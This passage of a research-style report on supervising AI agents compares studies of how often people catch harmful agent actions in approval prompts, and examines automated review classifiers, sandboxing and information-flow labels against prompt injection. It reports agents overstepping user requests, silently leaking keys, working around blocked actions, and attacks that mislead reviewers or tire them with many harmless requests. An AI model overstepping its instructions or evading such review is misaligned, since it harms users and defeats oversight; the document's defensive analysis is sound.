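Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. A user can quickly look over a letter or open a search result, but verifying a travel comparison or the authenticity of an email takes a lot of work. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and the tasks also differed in what had gone wrong, but it is still plausible. It matters for the customer list, which is an email task. If an alert contains only the words "this looks suspicious", the user has to search the supplier's document for the reason. Showing the address, the file's contents and the source of the request beside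 the alert would leave much less to search for.

Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but still missed the problem often said afterwards that they trusted the agent more. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They may have concluded that a system with visible safeguards was already doing the checking. Among people who saw the alert, those who missed the problem also rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it did (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5). Users may therefore like a dialog that did not protect them, and designers who ask only for users' opinions will not learn that it failed.

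Technical expertise gave no visible advantage either. With each of the three warnings, people with advanced computing experience noticed problems slightly less often than the others. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's work but trust its process. The gaps were only three to four percentage points and the groups were small, so this is weak evidence that experts do worse. People who had felt sure that they could spot problems with AI noticed about as many as people who had not.

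### A game about catching threats

Participants in that experiment had no particular reason to look for an attack. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Alex Wauters, 2026) reports on people who were mainly looking for threats. They played Wauters's browser game, approving or denying a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one in three threats.

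That result is far better than the testers', but the game rewards suspicion. About 34% of the commands were threats, the players knew this was a test, and the game froze for a couple of seconds after a mistake. Many players caught threats by blocking a large share of commands. Although 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time, while 7% of players approved everything. Players also missed threats more often towards the end of a run, although they may have been hurrying to beat the clock.

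The kind of threat made a large difference:

| Kind of command | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes, such as adding a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords and keys | 35.0% |

People missed commands that threatened confidential data about three times as often as they missed a command that would destroy the computer. The most frequently missed threat was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of players approved. This command runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside address. The agent's history displayed the script directly above the prompt, but outside the part of the screen that people read before answering. Players missed the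 three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other threats that sent data out or ran untrusted code.

### Prompts that show commands and not their effects

The same difficulty occurs outside games. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents destroyed, damaged or leaked files, or could have. They judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A few reports fall into both groups.

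Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Even a harmless action can be hard to recognise. When they asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, it showed a prompt with a shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it did not, made the replacement and then searched for the result. A user could have judged the action at a glance if the prompt had simply said that it would change "hello" to "replaced".

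These reports cannot show how often prompts fail, because people tend to post when an agent wipes their drive, not when they understand a prompt. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. The reports fit that explanation because they describe both problems, but they do not measure whether the prompts cause users to allow everything.

Some experimental evidence supports describing an action's effects. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and kept the technical names behind an icon. The 34 people who were asked to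 approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, while 94.1% of the necessary ones went ahead.

Their answers depended heavily on the action. When the agent wanted to phone the airport to confirm a flight, 88% approved, although nobody had asked for a call. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling, while 35% let it read private messages and 35% let it read recent bank transactions. Some of these approvals were surely deliberate, since a person may welcome a helpful phone call that was not part of the task. Yan's 40% unsafe approval rate therefore includes some actions that the users were happy with. The experiment did not compare the plain-language prompts with technical ones, so the wording may not fully explain the results. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared different displays of the same evidence. A dialog built around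 consequences was associated with fewer unsafe approvals than a full log, although the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Why the catch rates differ

People caught 13.6% of the harmful requests in one of these studies and about two thirds in another, but the studies differed in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Who took part | How common the problems were | What people expected | Caught |
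|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt in each session | An evaluation of some kind | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 303 people, mostly frequent AI users | One in every task | Ordinary tasks, with a warning about risks | 8.6% to 25.0% noticed something |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 actions | A study of working with an AI assistant | 59.6% |
| Wauters | People who chose to play | About 34% of commands | A game about catching threats | About 67% |

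The share of threats probably matters mainly through its effect on what people expect. The two highest catch rates come from the two studies in which more than a third of the requests were bad, and a person who has just refused one request has a reason to read the next one closely. But every task in the experiment by Li and colleagues contained a problem, and most people still missed it. Wauters's players knew that there were threats and were penalized for each mistake. Yan's participants had answered questions about spending, sending, deleting and private data before they began, so they were already thinking about permissions. Participants in the other two studies had much less to put them on guard.

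Everyday users resemble the testers more than the players. They rarely see harmful requests, they get no score showing when they have missed one, and they have work to finish. The game's catch rate is therefore too high to predict how office workers would do. The testers' rate may be too low, because office workers care about their own files.

Yan's participants came from outside the software industry and caught far more than Anthropic's professional testers, so differences in expertise do not explain the pattern. Yan's participants had an easier question to answer. Anyone can say whether they want an agent to read their private messages. To judge a shell command, a person needs to know what it does, which files it touches and often what those files contain. Expertise helps with the first, but does little for the other two if the prompt omits that information. For the customer list, the relevant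 expert is the employee who knows the firm's suppliers, and being a programmer would not help.

The best evidence on ease of checking comes from comparisons within a single study, where similar people face the same share of threats. Players missed obviously destructive commands 11.7% of the time and the most-missed disguised command 64.7% of the time. The alert helped most of the people who noticed a bad search result, but it did little for those dealing with email. These gaps are as large as many of the gaps between studies. Designers can also control how easy a prompt is to check, but they can't arrange for real users to face a threat in every third prompt.

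### Reasonable trust and inattention

A quick approval can be sensible. If someone asks an agent to run a project's tests in an isolated copy with nothing confidential in it, they gain little by studying the request to run them. Their trust depends on facts that would be different if the request were dangerous, such as the isolation or the request's match with the task. An inattentive user would have approved whatever the prompt said. The two kinds of approval look the same in a log of clicks, so telling them apart requires seeing how the user responds when the request changes.

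Code review shows how hard they are to separate. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. When the reviews were sorted by the reviewer's experience with agents, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% over the same range.

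Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, had too much work, or become habituated. They favour habituation under a growing workload, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. That is weak evidence, since better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. Two other results narrow the possibilities. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become lenient about everything. But the agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they cannot rule out that the agents improved.

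Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes outright. Code reviewers can read the whole change, ask questions and wait a day before answering, whereas a confirmation dialog usually interrupts someone who wants the agent to continue.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said that they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. People could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

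Most respondents also described habits that sound like reasonable trust. They said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at requests they did not expect (63.6%). They also said they were more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment (82.2%) and less willing when a request did not fit the task (67.3%). If people behave as they say, they are paying attention to roughly the right requests.

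The survey may overstate how carefully people review requests, because the respondents were volunteers recruited through the researchers' contacts and online communities, and they were describing their own diligence. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 75.9% of participants had said that they often check an AI's output, and those who claimed to check most were no better at noticing problems. Some of the habits reported in the survey also leave gaps. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to approve a request that only reads data. But an agent has to read a confidential file before it can send it, so an employee who approves "read `customers.csv`" gives up the first chance to stop the disclosure. Reading passwords and keys was also among the threats that Wauters's players missed most.

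Approving more can also reflect a different way of supervising. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic's usage data from February 2026 show that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5%. They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of checking each step in advance. This works well for file edits that the user can undo, but it doesn't help with an email that has already been sent by the time anyone interrupts.

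Leaks cause a further problem for trust based on experience. Users usually find out when an agent deletes the wrong folder, and they become more careful, but they may never learn that an agent has sent a file to a stranger. In 8% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell what the user knew, the affected person did not know about the harm, typically because the agent had silently passed on passwords or keys. A user who is unaware of a leak continues to count that approval as harmless. A long record without visible trouble is therefore much better evidence that an agent does not destroy data than that it does not leak it.

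Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may approve out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. The warning applies to any system that learns from past clicks when to stop asking. An employee who has approved 20 payment replies to suppliers has shown, at most, that they are willing to send payment replies. If the system learns "this user allows email to suppliers", it can email the customer list to a supplier without a prompt.

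## Deciding which actions need the user's approval

Each confirmation dialog can make the others less useful, because people get used to them. Anthropic's testers, for instance, had a catch rate of about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Adding prompts as a precaution may therefore make the agent less safe.

A designer can choose among five approaches, and most products combine several of them:

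- ask about every action;
- ask only about actions that are risky or hard to undo;
- let the user write rules in advance;
- let a model review each action instead of the user;
- confine the agent so that it cannot do the harmful thing and no question is needed.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A prompt prevents a loss only if the action is harmful and the person stops it. This gives a simple rule. Ask when:

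chance of harm × loss × share of harmful requests a person stops > cost of the interruption

The figures in this table are illustrative, except for the two catch rates, which come from Anthropic's testers. A harmful action costs $5,000. Answering a prompt takes ten seconds of someone's time at $60 an hour, or $0.17.

| Chance of harm | Share a person stops | Benefit of asking | Cost of asking | Worth asking? |
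|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | $0.68 | $0.17 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | $0.25 | $0.17 | Barely |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | $0.07 | $0.17 | No |

Asking the user is worthwhile when the expected loss (the chance of harm times the loss) is greater than the cost of asking divided by the catch rate. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the expected loss has to be above $1.23. At 5%, it has to be above $3.33. If a clearer dialog led people to stop half of all harmful requests, the threshold would fall to $0.33, so the dialog would be worth showing more often.

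The rule omits several factors. People sometimes refuse harmless actions, which leaves work undone. The ten-second estimate includes the click but not the user's lost train of thought or the hours an agent waits for someone who has gone home. The loss is also hard to estimate when it falls on others, as it would on the 412 customers whose phone numbers leaked. The rule can also change the chance of harm, because attackers who learn that an agent never asks for approval of small payments will request small payments.

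The rule also leaves out how each prompt affects the others. Suppose an agent asks for approval of ten actions a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5,000 loss, and the user stops 17% of the harmful ones. The prompts save $8.50 a day on average. The designer then adds prompts for 50 safer actions a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the same loss, and the user now stops only 5% of harmful actions across all 60 prompts. The prompts now save $3.75 a day on average and take six times as long to answer. This example assumes that the extra prompts cause the whole drop, which Anthropic's comparison cannot establish because it was between different testers.

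### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this effect in a simulation rather than a study of people. Turan labelled 125 possible coding-agent actions as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Software scored the risk of each action, using a language model for the unclear cases. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. The reviewer caught every dangerous action it was shown until it reached a fixed number of reviews, called the capacity. Each review after that lowered its chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

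| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was always worse than sending about two thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from assuming that the reviewer gets tired. If the reviewer never tired, reviewing everything would be safest. The percentages don't carry over to real products because two thirds of Turan's actions needed approval or were forbidden, whereas most of what an office agent does is harmless. The simulated reviewer also made no mistakes at first, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on.

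Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones to wear the reviewer out, a tactic already used against security teams. The reviewer had a capacity of 25. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. Prompt injection might make this attack practical, because a document that can get an agent to propose one action may be able to get it to propose 50.

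### Sorting actions by risk and reversibility

To ask only about risky actions, a system has to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. The harm is usually small if the user can undo the action. For example, Claude Code's automatic mode can edit files in the user's project without review, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and letting the user undo the action afterwards. Yan did not test this, and a countdown helps only if the user is watching.

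The chance of harm is harder to estimate. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting, based on their names and descriptions. Its main label agreed with human annotators on 90% of 100 tools that Yan had not used to develop it. Yan then simulated rules that each banned one kind of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan deliberately included difficult tools in the test, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower.

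Even a perfect version of this program would not solve the problem of the customer list, because it checks what a tool can do, not what the agent is about to do with it. The payment reply and the email with `customers.csv` both use the email-sending tool, so a system has to examine the recipient and the attachment to tell them apart.

Agents can also achieve a risky result through an action that the designer considered safe. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was not. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files, which automated review does not check. In cleanup tasks where the usual command was unavailable, agents instead edited the files that record the system's state. Automated review missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions in those tasks. Designers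 should therefore consider what an agent could achieve with a kind of action before exempting it from review.

People may also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes. The cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe, while the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more closely, but one risk threshold is unlikely to suit every user.

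### When in a task to ask

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied where to place checks during a long task. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. Participants typically looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it, and waited for the agent to redo the rest. Checking only at the end can waste a lot of work, because an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time.

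Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time for the whole task. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check is at step *j*. The expected time is the sum of three parts:

- the time to check step *j*;
- the probability that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all correct, times the expected time for the steps after *j*;
- for each step where the first error could be, the probability that it is there, times the time needed to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish the task.

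The calculation works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the next checkpoint that gives the lowest total. It places checks more often when steps are unreliable or repairs are slow, and less often when the checks themselves are slow.

In one experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. With checks during the task, they took an average of 229 seconds, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The extra checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. The overall reduction would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent, because six of the seven tasks each person supervised contained an error. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the checks during the task.

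The model accounts only for time and treats every error as one the agent can fix by redoing the work, but an email can't be taken back once it has reached a stranger. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions should always have a checkpoint, however accurate the agent is. Their findings are more useful for the steps that lead up to such an action. If the agent shows early that it plans to attach the customer list, the user can correct the plan before the agent writes the email.

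### Rules the user writes in advance

Standing rules seem to let users decide once instead of 20 times a day. Yan's experiment of August 2026 tested them too, with 113 participants in three groups supervising the same simulated day. One group of 34 approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model had already allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten for the participants to decide, including all seven that exceeded the task. The remaining 35 set four rules before they began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

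People who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than people who approved each action. The difference was 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked a smaller share than the group with automated review, by 14.5 points, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

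The main reason is that people had postponed most of their decisions. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". People approved 66.8% of the "ask" prompts about excessive actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in the group with rules, users had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

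It is unclear why people with rules approved so much more. Stricter people may have written "never" in their rules and so not been prompted, leaving more lenient people to answer the prompts. But that can't be the whole explanation, because 19 of all 35 people with rules (54%) let the agent read private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 who were asked to approve each action (35%). Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already done the careful part. Yan's experiment can't test this because it compared complete designs.

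The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. After accounting for the time spent writing the rules, users saved about 13 seconds, but this estimate is too uncertain to rely on. Yan expects the saving to grow over a longer period because users write the rules only once.

The rules were also broad. Every request for private information in the simulated day was excessive, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the agent needed. But 23 of the 35 chose "ask", which was reasonable because they didn't know what the agent would request. Yan suggests that a system could propose narrower rules after repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. Such a rule would allow replies to the supplier but stop an email to an unknown address. It should also cover attachments, because the firm doesn't want its regular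 suppliers to have the customer list either.

Some users state rules in conversation, for example by telling a coding agent not to publish its changes. According to Anthropic's current documentation, automated review in Claude Code treats such a statement as a reason to block the action. But the rule can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. A user who wants a guarantee has to put the rule in the settings.

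### Letting a model decide

Claude Code's automated review, called auto mode, first applies the user's own rules, then allows most edits inside the project and actions that only read data. A separate model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else. It starts with a quick yes or no, which Anthropic tuned to block when in doubt. The classifier reasons through the case and decides again only if the first answer is to block.

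Anthropic tested the two steps on 10,000 of its employees' ordinary tool calls. The quick step alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second step reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second step raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's explanations. In the customer list example, it would receive the request to answer an email and a proposed message with `customers.csv` attached. The supplier's document could not mislead the classifier directly, and the classifier could block the message because the user never asked to send that file. But it could not determine where the recipient's address came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection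 against injection.

In OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, the reviewer also sees relevant tool outputs, which can include documents, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It could therefore detect that the address came from the supplier's attachment, but it would also receive the malicious instructions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

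The miss rates vary widely between tests:

| Source | What the reviewer had to catch | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that overstepped the request | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | Attacks from the testing firm Apollo Research | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
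| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic prompt injections that ran code or sent data out | 0.7% |
| Ji and colleagues | Dangerous actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |

The 17% is imprecise because it is based on about nine missed actions. The 81.0% includes file edits that the classifier did not review. Among the 160 actions it did review, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues chose tasks that were hard to judge, and they note that their result does not contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary work. Automated review evidently does much worse when the user's instructions leave the scope open.

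Anthropic's own analysis points to the same weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history. The user could quickly clarify this, so a good time to ask is when the reviewer sees a serious effect but cannot find a clear request for it.

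Another test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, shows mainly that Anthropic's newest models themselves resisted the prompt injection attacks it used. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against these models in auto mode, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even without this protection.

### When the question comes back to the user

When automated review blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code returns to ordinary prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed approval and the reviewer refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

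There may be a case for asking the user about every blocked action. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and the reviewer blocks 89% of the harmful ones and 0.4% of the rest. It would block 89 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. Nearly one in five blocked actions would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 overall, so the rule for when to ask would strongly favour asking.

But that rule assumes that the action will run unless someone stops it, whereas prompting the user about a blocked action can only release it. If users stopped 13.6% of the harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, they would release 77 of the 89. Users might be more careful with a rare prompt that explains the reviewer's objection, but none of these studies measured this. Until someone does, a dialog about a blocked action should make refusal the default and state the objection clearly.

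Both companies let users approve actions the reviewer has blocked, without interrupting them at each block. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and the user can let the agent retry one. In Codex, the user can approve a single retry of one exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it.

### Frequent prompts or opaque review

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users control an agent's permissions. Twelve tried to reduce the user's work, eleven defined permissions formally, and twelve enforced them predictably, either with ordinary software or by asking the user. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

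The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automated review that users could barely see or control. Four relied at least partly on frequent prompts. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered and offered no way to approve any in advance. In the Claude chatbot, a hidden review approved an email draft, and users could turn that review off only by blocking the tool or removing its access. Codex had a visible setting for automated review, but it applied to every tool in the session. Because the products' code is closed, the researchers could judge the permission systems only from the outside.

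At the time, both Claude and Codex asked the user by default. Anthropic has since moved further towards automated review. It released auto mode for Claude Code as a preview in March 2026 and made it generally available in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Auto mode became the default for several plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. In current versions of Claude Code, new interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use its settings for US health privacy law, where they still start with manual approval. OpenAI has been more cautious. Its documentation for the ChatGPT desktop app recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users have to enable automated review in the settings before they can select it.

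Automated review is still opaque, but less so than in the survey. Claude Code can print its full list of rules, and OpenAI publishes the policy that Codex's reviewer follows. Individual decisions are harder to examine. When Claude Code blocks an action, it usually gives only the name of a rule as the reason, such as "Data Exfiltration". Codex's reviewer writes a rationale, and the software keeps transcripts of its reviews on the user's computer, but few office workers are likely to look for them. If the reviewer wrongly approves an email, the user may never learn that it made a decision.

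### Making the question unnecessary

Confining the agent avoids both problems for any action it cannot take. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex runs in a sandbox, an area that the operating system closes off from the rest of the computer. By default, the agent has no network access and can usually change files only in the current project. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. If too many harmless actions still need review, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox's boundary first, for instance by allowing one command or folder.

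Confinement also has drawbacks. Anthropic notes that users have to configure a sandbox for each new capability and that network access breaks the isolation. An agent that answers email has to send messages out, so the firm in the example cannot cut it off completely. The firm could still give the agent access to correspondence and invoices but not the customer file, and let it reply only to people already in the conversation. The user would then never see a dialog about the customer list.

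If the agent sometimes needs the customer file, the firm can still keep prompts rare. The agent can automatically send replies without attachments to known suppliers, and ask before it sends personal data to an address the firm has never used. Ordinary software can check both conditions by looking at the attachment and the firm's past email. However, the system needs a record of where the agent found the address to show the user that it came from the supplier's document. The same record could also reduce the number of prompts, because the system could recognise actions that no untrusted source had influenced.

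## Tracing where the data came from and who could read it

Asking the agent where it found the address is simple but unreliable, because the model writes its answer after reading the supplier's document, which can contain instructions about what to say. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of a fake bug report containing instructions to publish a project's secrets and the line "Do not mention this instruction in your reply." Even without an attacker, the model can name the wrong source by mistake.

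Ordinary software therefore has to keep the record as the agent works. The established method is information-flow control, which labels data, carries the labels through every operation, and checks them before an action runs. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* points out that the check does not depend on the model's judgement, and that an attacker who writes a document cannot change its label.

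### Labels and how they combine

Each piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label records who could have influenced the data. It can be simply "trusted" or "untrusted", or it can list the possible sources. The confidentiality label records who may read the data. It can be "public" or "secret", or it can list the permitted readers.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rules for combining labels. If the agent makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then:

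- sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

When an agent combines two inputs, the result has the sources of both, because anyone who influenced either input may have influenced the result. Only people who could read both inputs should be allowed to read the result, because it may reveal something from either.

Microsoft illustrates the second rule with an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, wrote to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only people allowed to read both may read what it writes: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore cannot answer Marco without asking Alex.

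Software usually can't tell which parts of the input a model used. The cautious solution is to give everything the model writes the combined label of its context, which is everything it has read.

Somebody also has to choose the original labels. For an email, the label can list the sender and the recipients as the permitted readers. Mail servers can often verify the sender's address but not the truth of the message, so the address and the message can have different integrity labels. GitHub's connection for agents takes a cruder approach and labels everything in a private code repository as trusted, which would include any text from a stranger that an employee had pasted there.

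### The check before a tool call

Costa and colleagues describe two checks that software can run before a tool call:

- **Trusted action:** only trusted sources influenced the decision to make the call.
- **Permitted flow:** every recipient is a permitted reader of the data.

The table applies the labels to the running example, assuming that the agent attaches `customers.csv` without opening it and that the system trusts only the user and the firm's staff. The user's request has no restriction on readers, which is the usual default.

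| Item | Possible sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | User | Anyone |
| Supplier's email | Supplier | User, supplier |
| Attached document | Supplier, unknown author | User, supplier |
| `customers.csv` | Firm's staff | Firm's staff, including the user |
| Proposed recipient's address | User, supplier, unknown author | User, supplier |
| Proposed email with the file | User, supplier, unknown author, firm's staff | User |

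The proposed email fails both checks. The supplier and an unknown author influenced the decision to send it, and the recipient is not a permitted reader.

The address could have come from any of three texts, because the model read them all before choosing it. The system can narrow this down by searching the texts for the address, which appears only in the attached document. It can find out who would gain access by removing the permitted readers from the list of recipients. Microsoft has published a rule for a chat tool that does this and lists the new readers in its question to the user.

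The dialog can now show that the address came from the attached document, that only the firm's staff may read the file, and that the recipient is not on the staff. The labels do not include the number of customers in the file or the firm's history with the address, so software has to look those up separately.

A designer also has to decide whether an email must pass both checks or only one. The choice affects the payment reply and the mistyped accountant's address from the start of this report as well:

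| Proposed email | Trusted action | Permitted flow | If one pass is enough | If both must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment reply to the supplier | Fails | Passes | Sends | Asks |
| Customer list to the address in the document | Fails | Fails | Asks | Asks |
| Customer list to the accountant's mistyped address | Passes | Fails | Sends | Asks |

Requiring an action to pass both checks catches both leaks but also produces a prompt for every reply to an outsider. If passing either check is enough, routine replies go through without a prompt, but so does the message to the mistyped address, because the instruction came from the user.

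Permitted flow alone would give the best result for these three emails, but Costa and colleagues note that it only limits the damage from prompt injection. The supplier's document could still make the agent promise to pay the invoice twice, and the email would pass because the supplier is allowed to read it. It makes sense to use permitted flow for ordinary correspondence and to require both checks for payments and other commitments.

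### How CaMeL and FIDES use labels

Two research systems from 2025 apply these ideas in different ways. The first is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. To extract something from an outside text, the program passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The software that runs the program records which values came from which others, and tags each value with its source and permitted readers.

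If the user asked for a reply to the supplier, the program would fetch the email, have the quarantined model draft an answer, and send it. The hidden paragraph could distort the wording of the answer, but it could not make the program attach the customer list, because the program has no step that attaches a file, so the user would never see a dialog about the list.

CaMeL asks the user to decide when a planned step depends on data that its rules classify as untrusted. In Willison's example, the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The user chose the action, but the address came from the email, so the system can ask the user to approve the message if the address is not a known one.

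FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. When a tool returns data that would make the context untrusted, FIDES stores the data and shows the model only a placeholder. The model then has three options:

- pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the contents;
- have a quarantined model extract something from the contents;
- open the contents, which makes the context untrusted.

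A designer can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, for instance on whether an email asks for a meeting. The designer may then decide to trust the answer, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into it.

In the original FIDES, a failed check blocks the tool call, and the agent can look for another way to finish the task. Microsoft has since added an experimental version to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. According to Microsoft's documentation, developers can turn a block into an approval prompt that names the tool and the label responsible. Microsoft calls these approvals "coarse". The framework's integrity label is only "trusted" or "untrusted", so the prompt cannot show that the problem lies in the supplier's attachment unless the system also keeps the list of sources.

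### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with matching prompt injection attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with checks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
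|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

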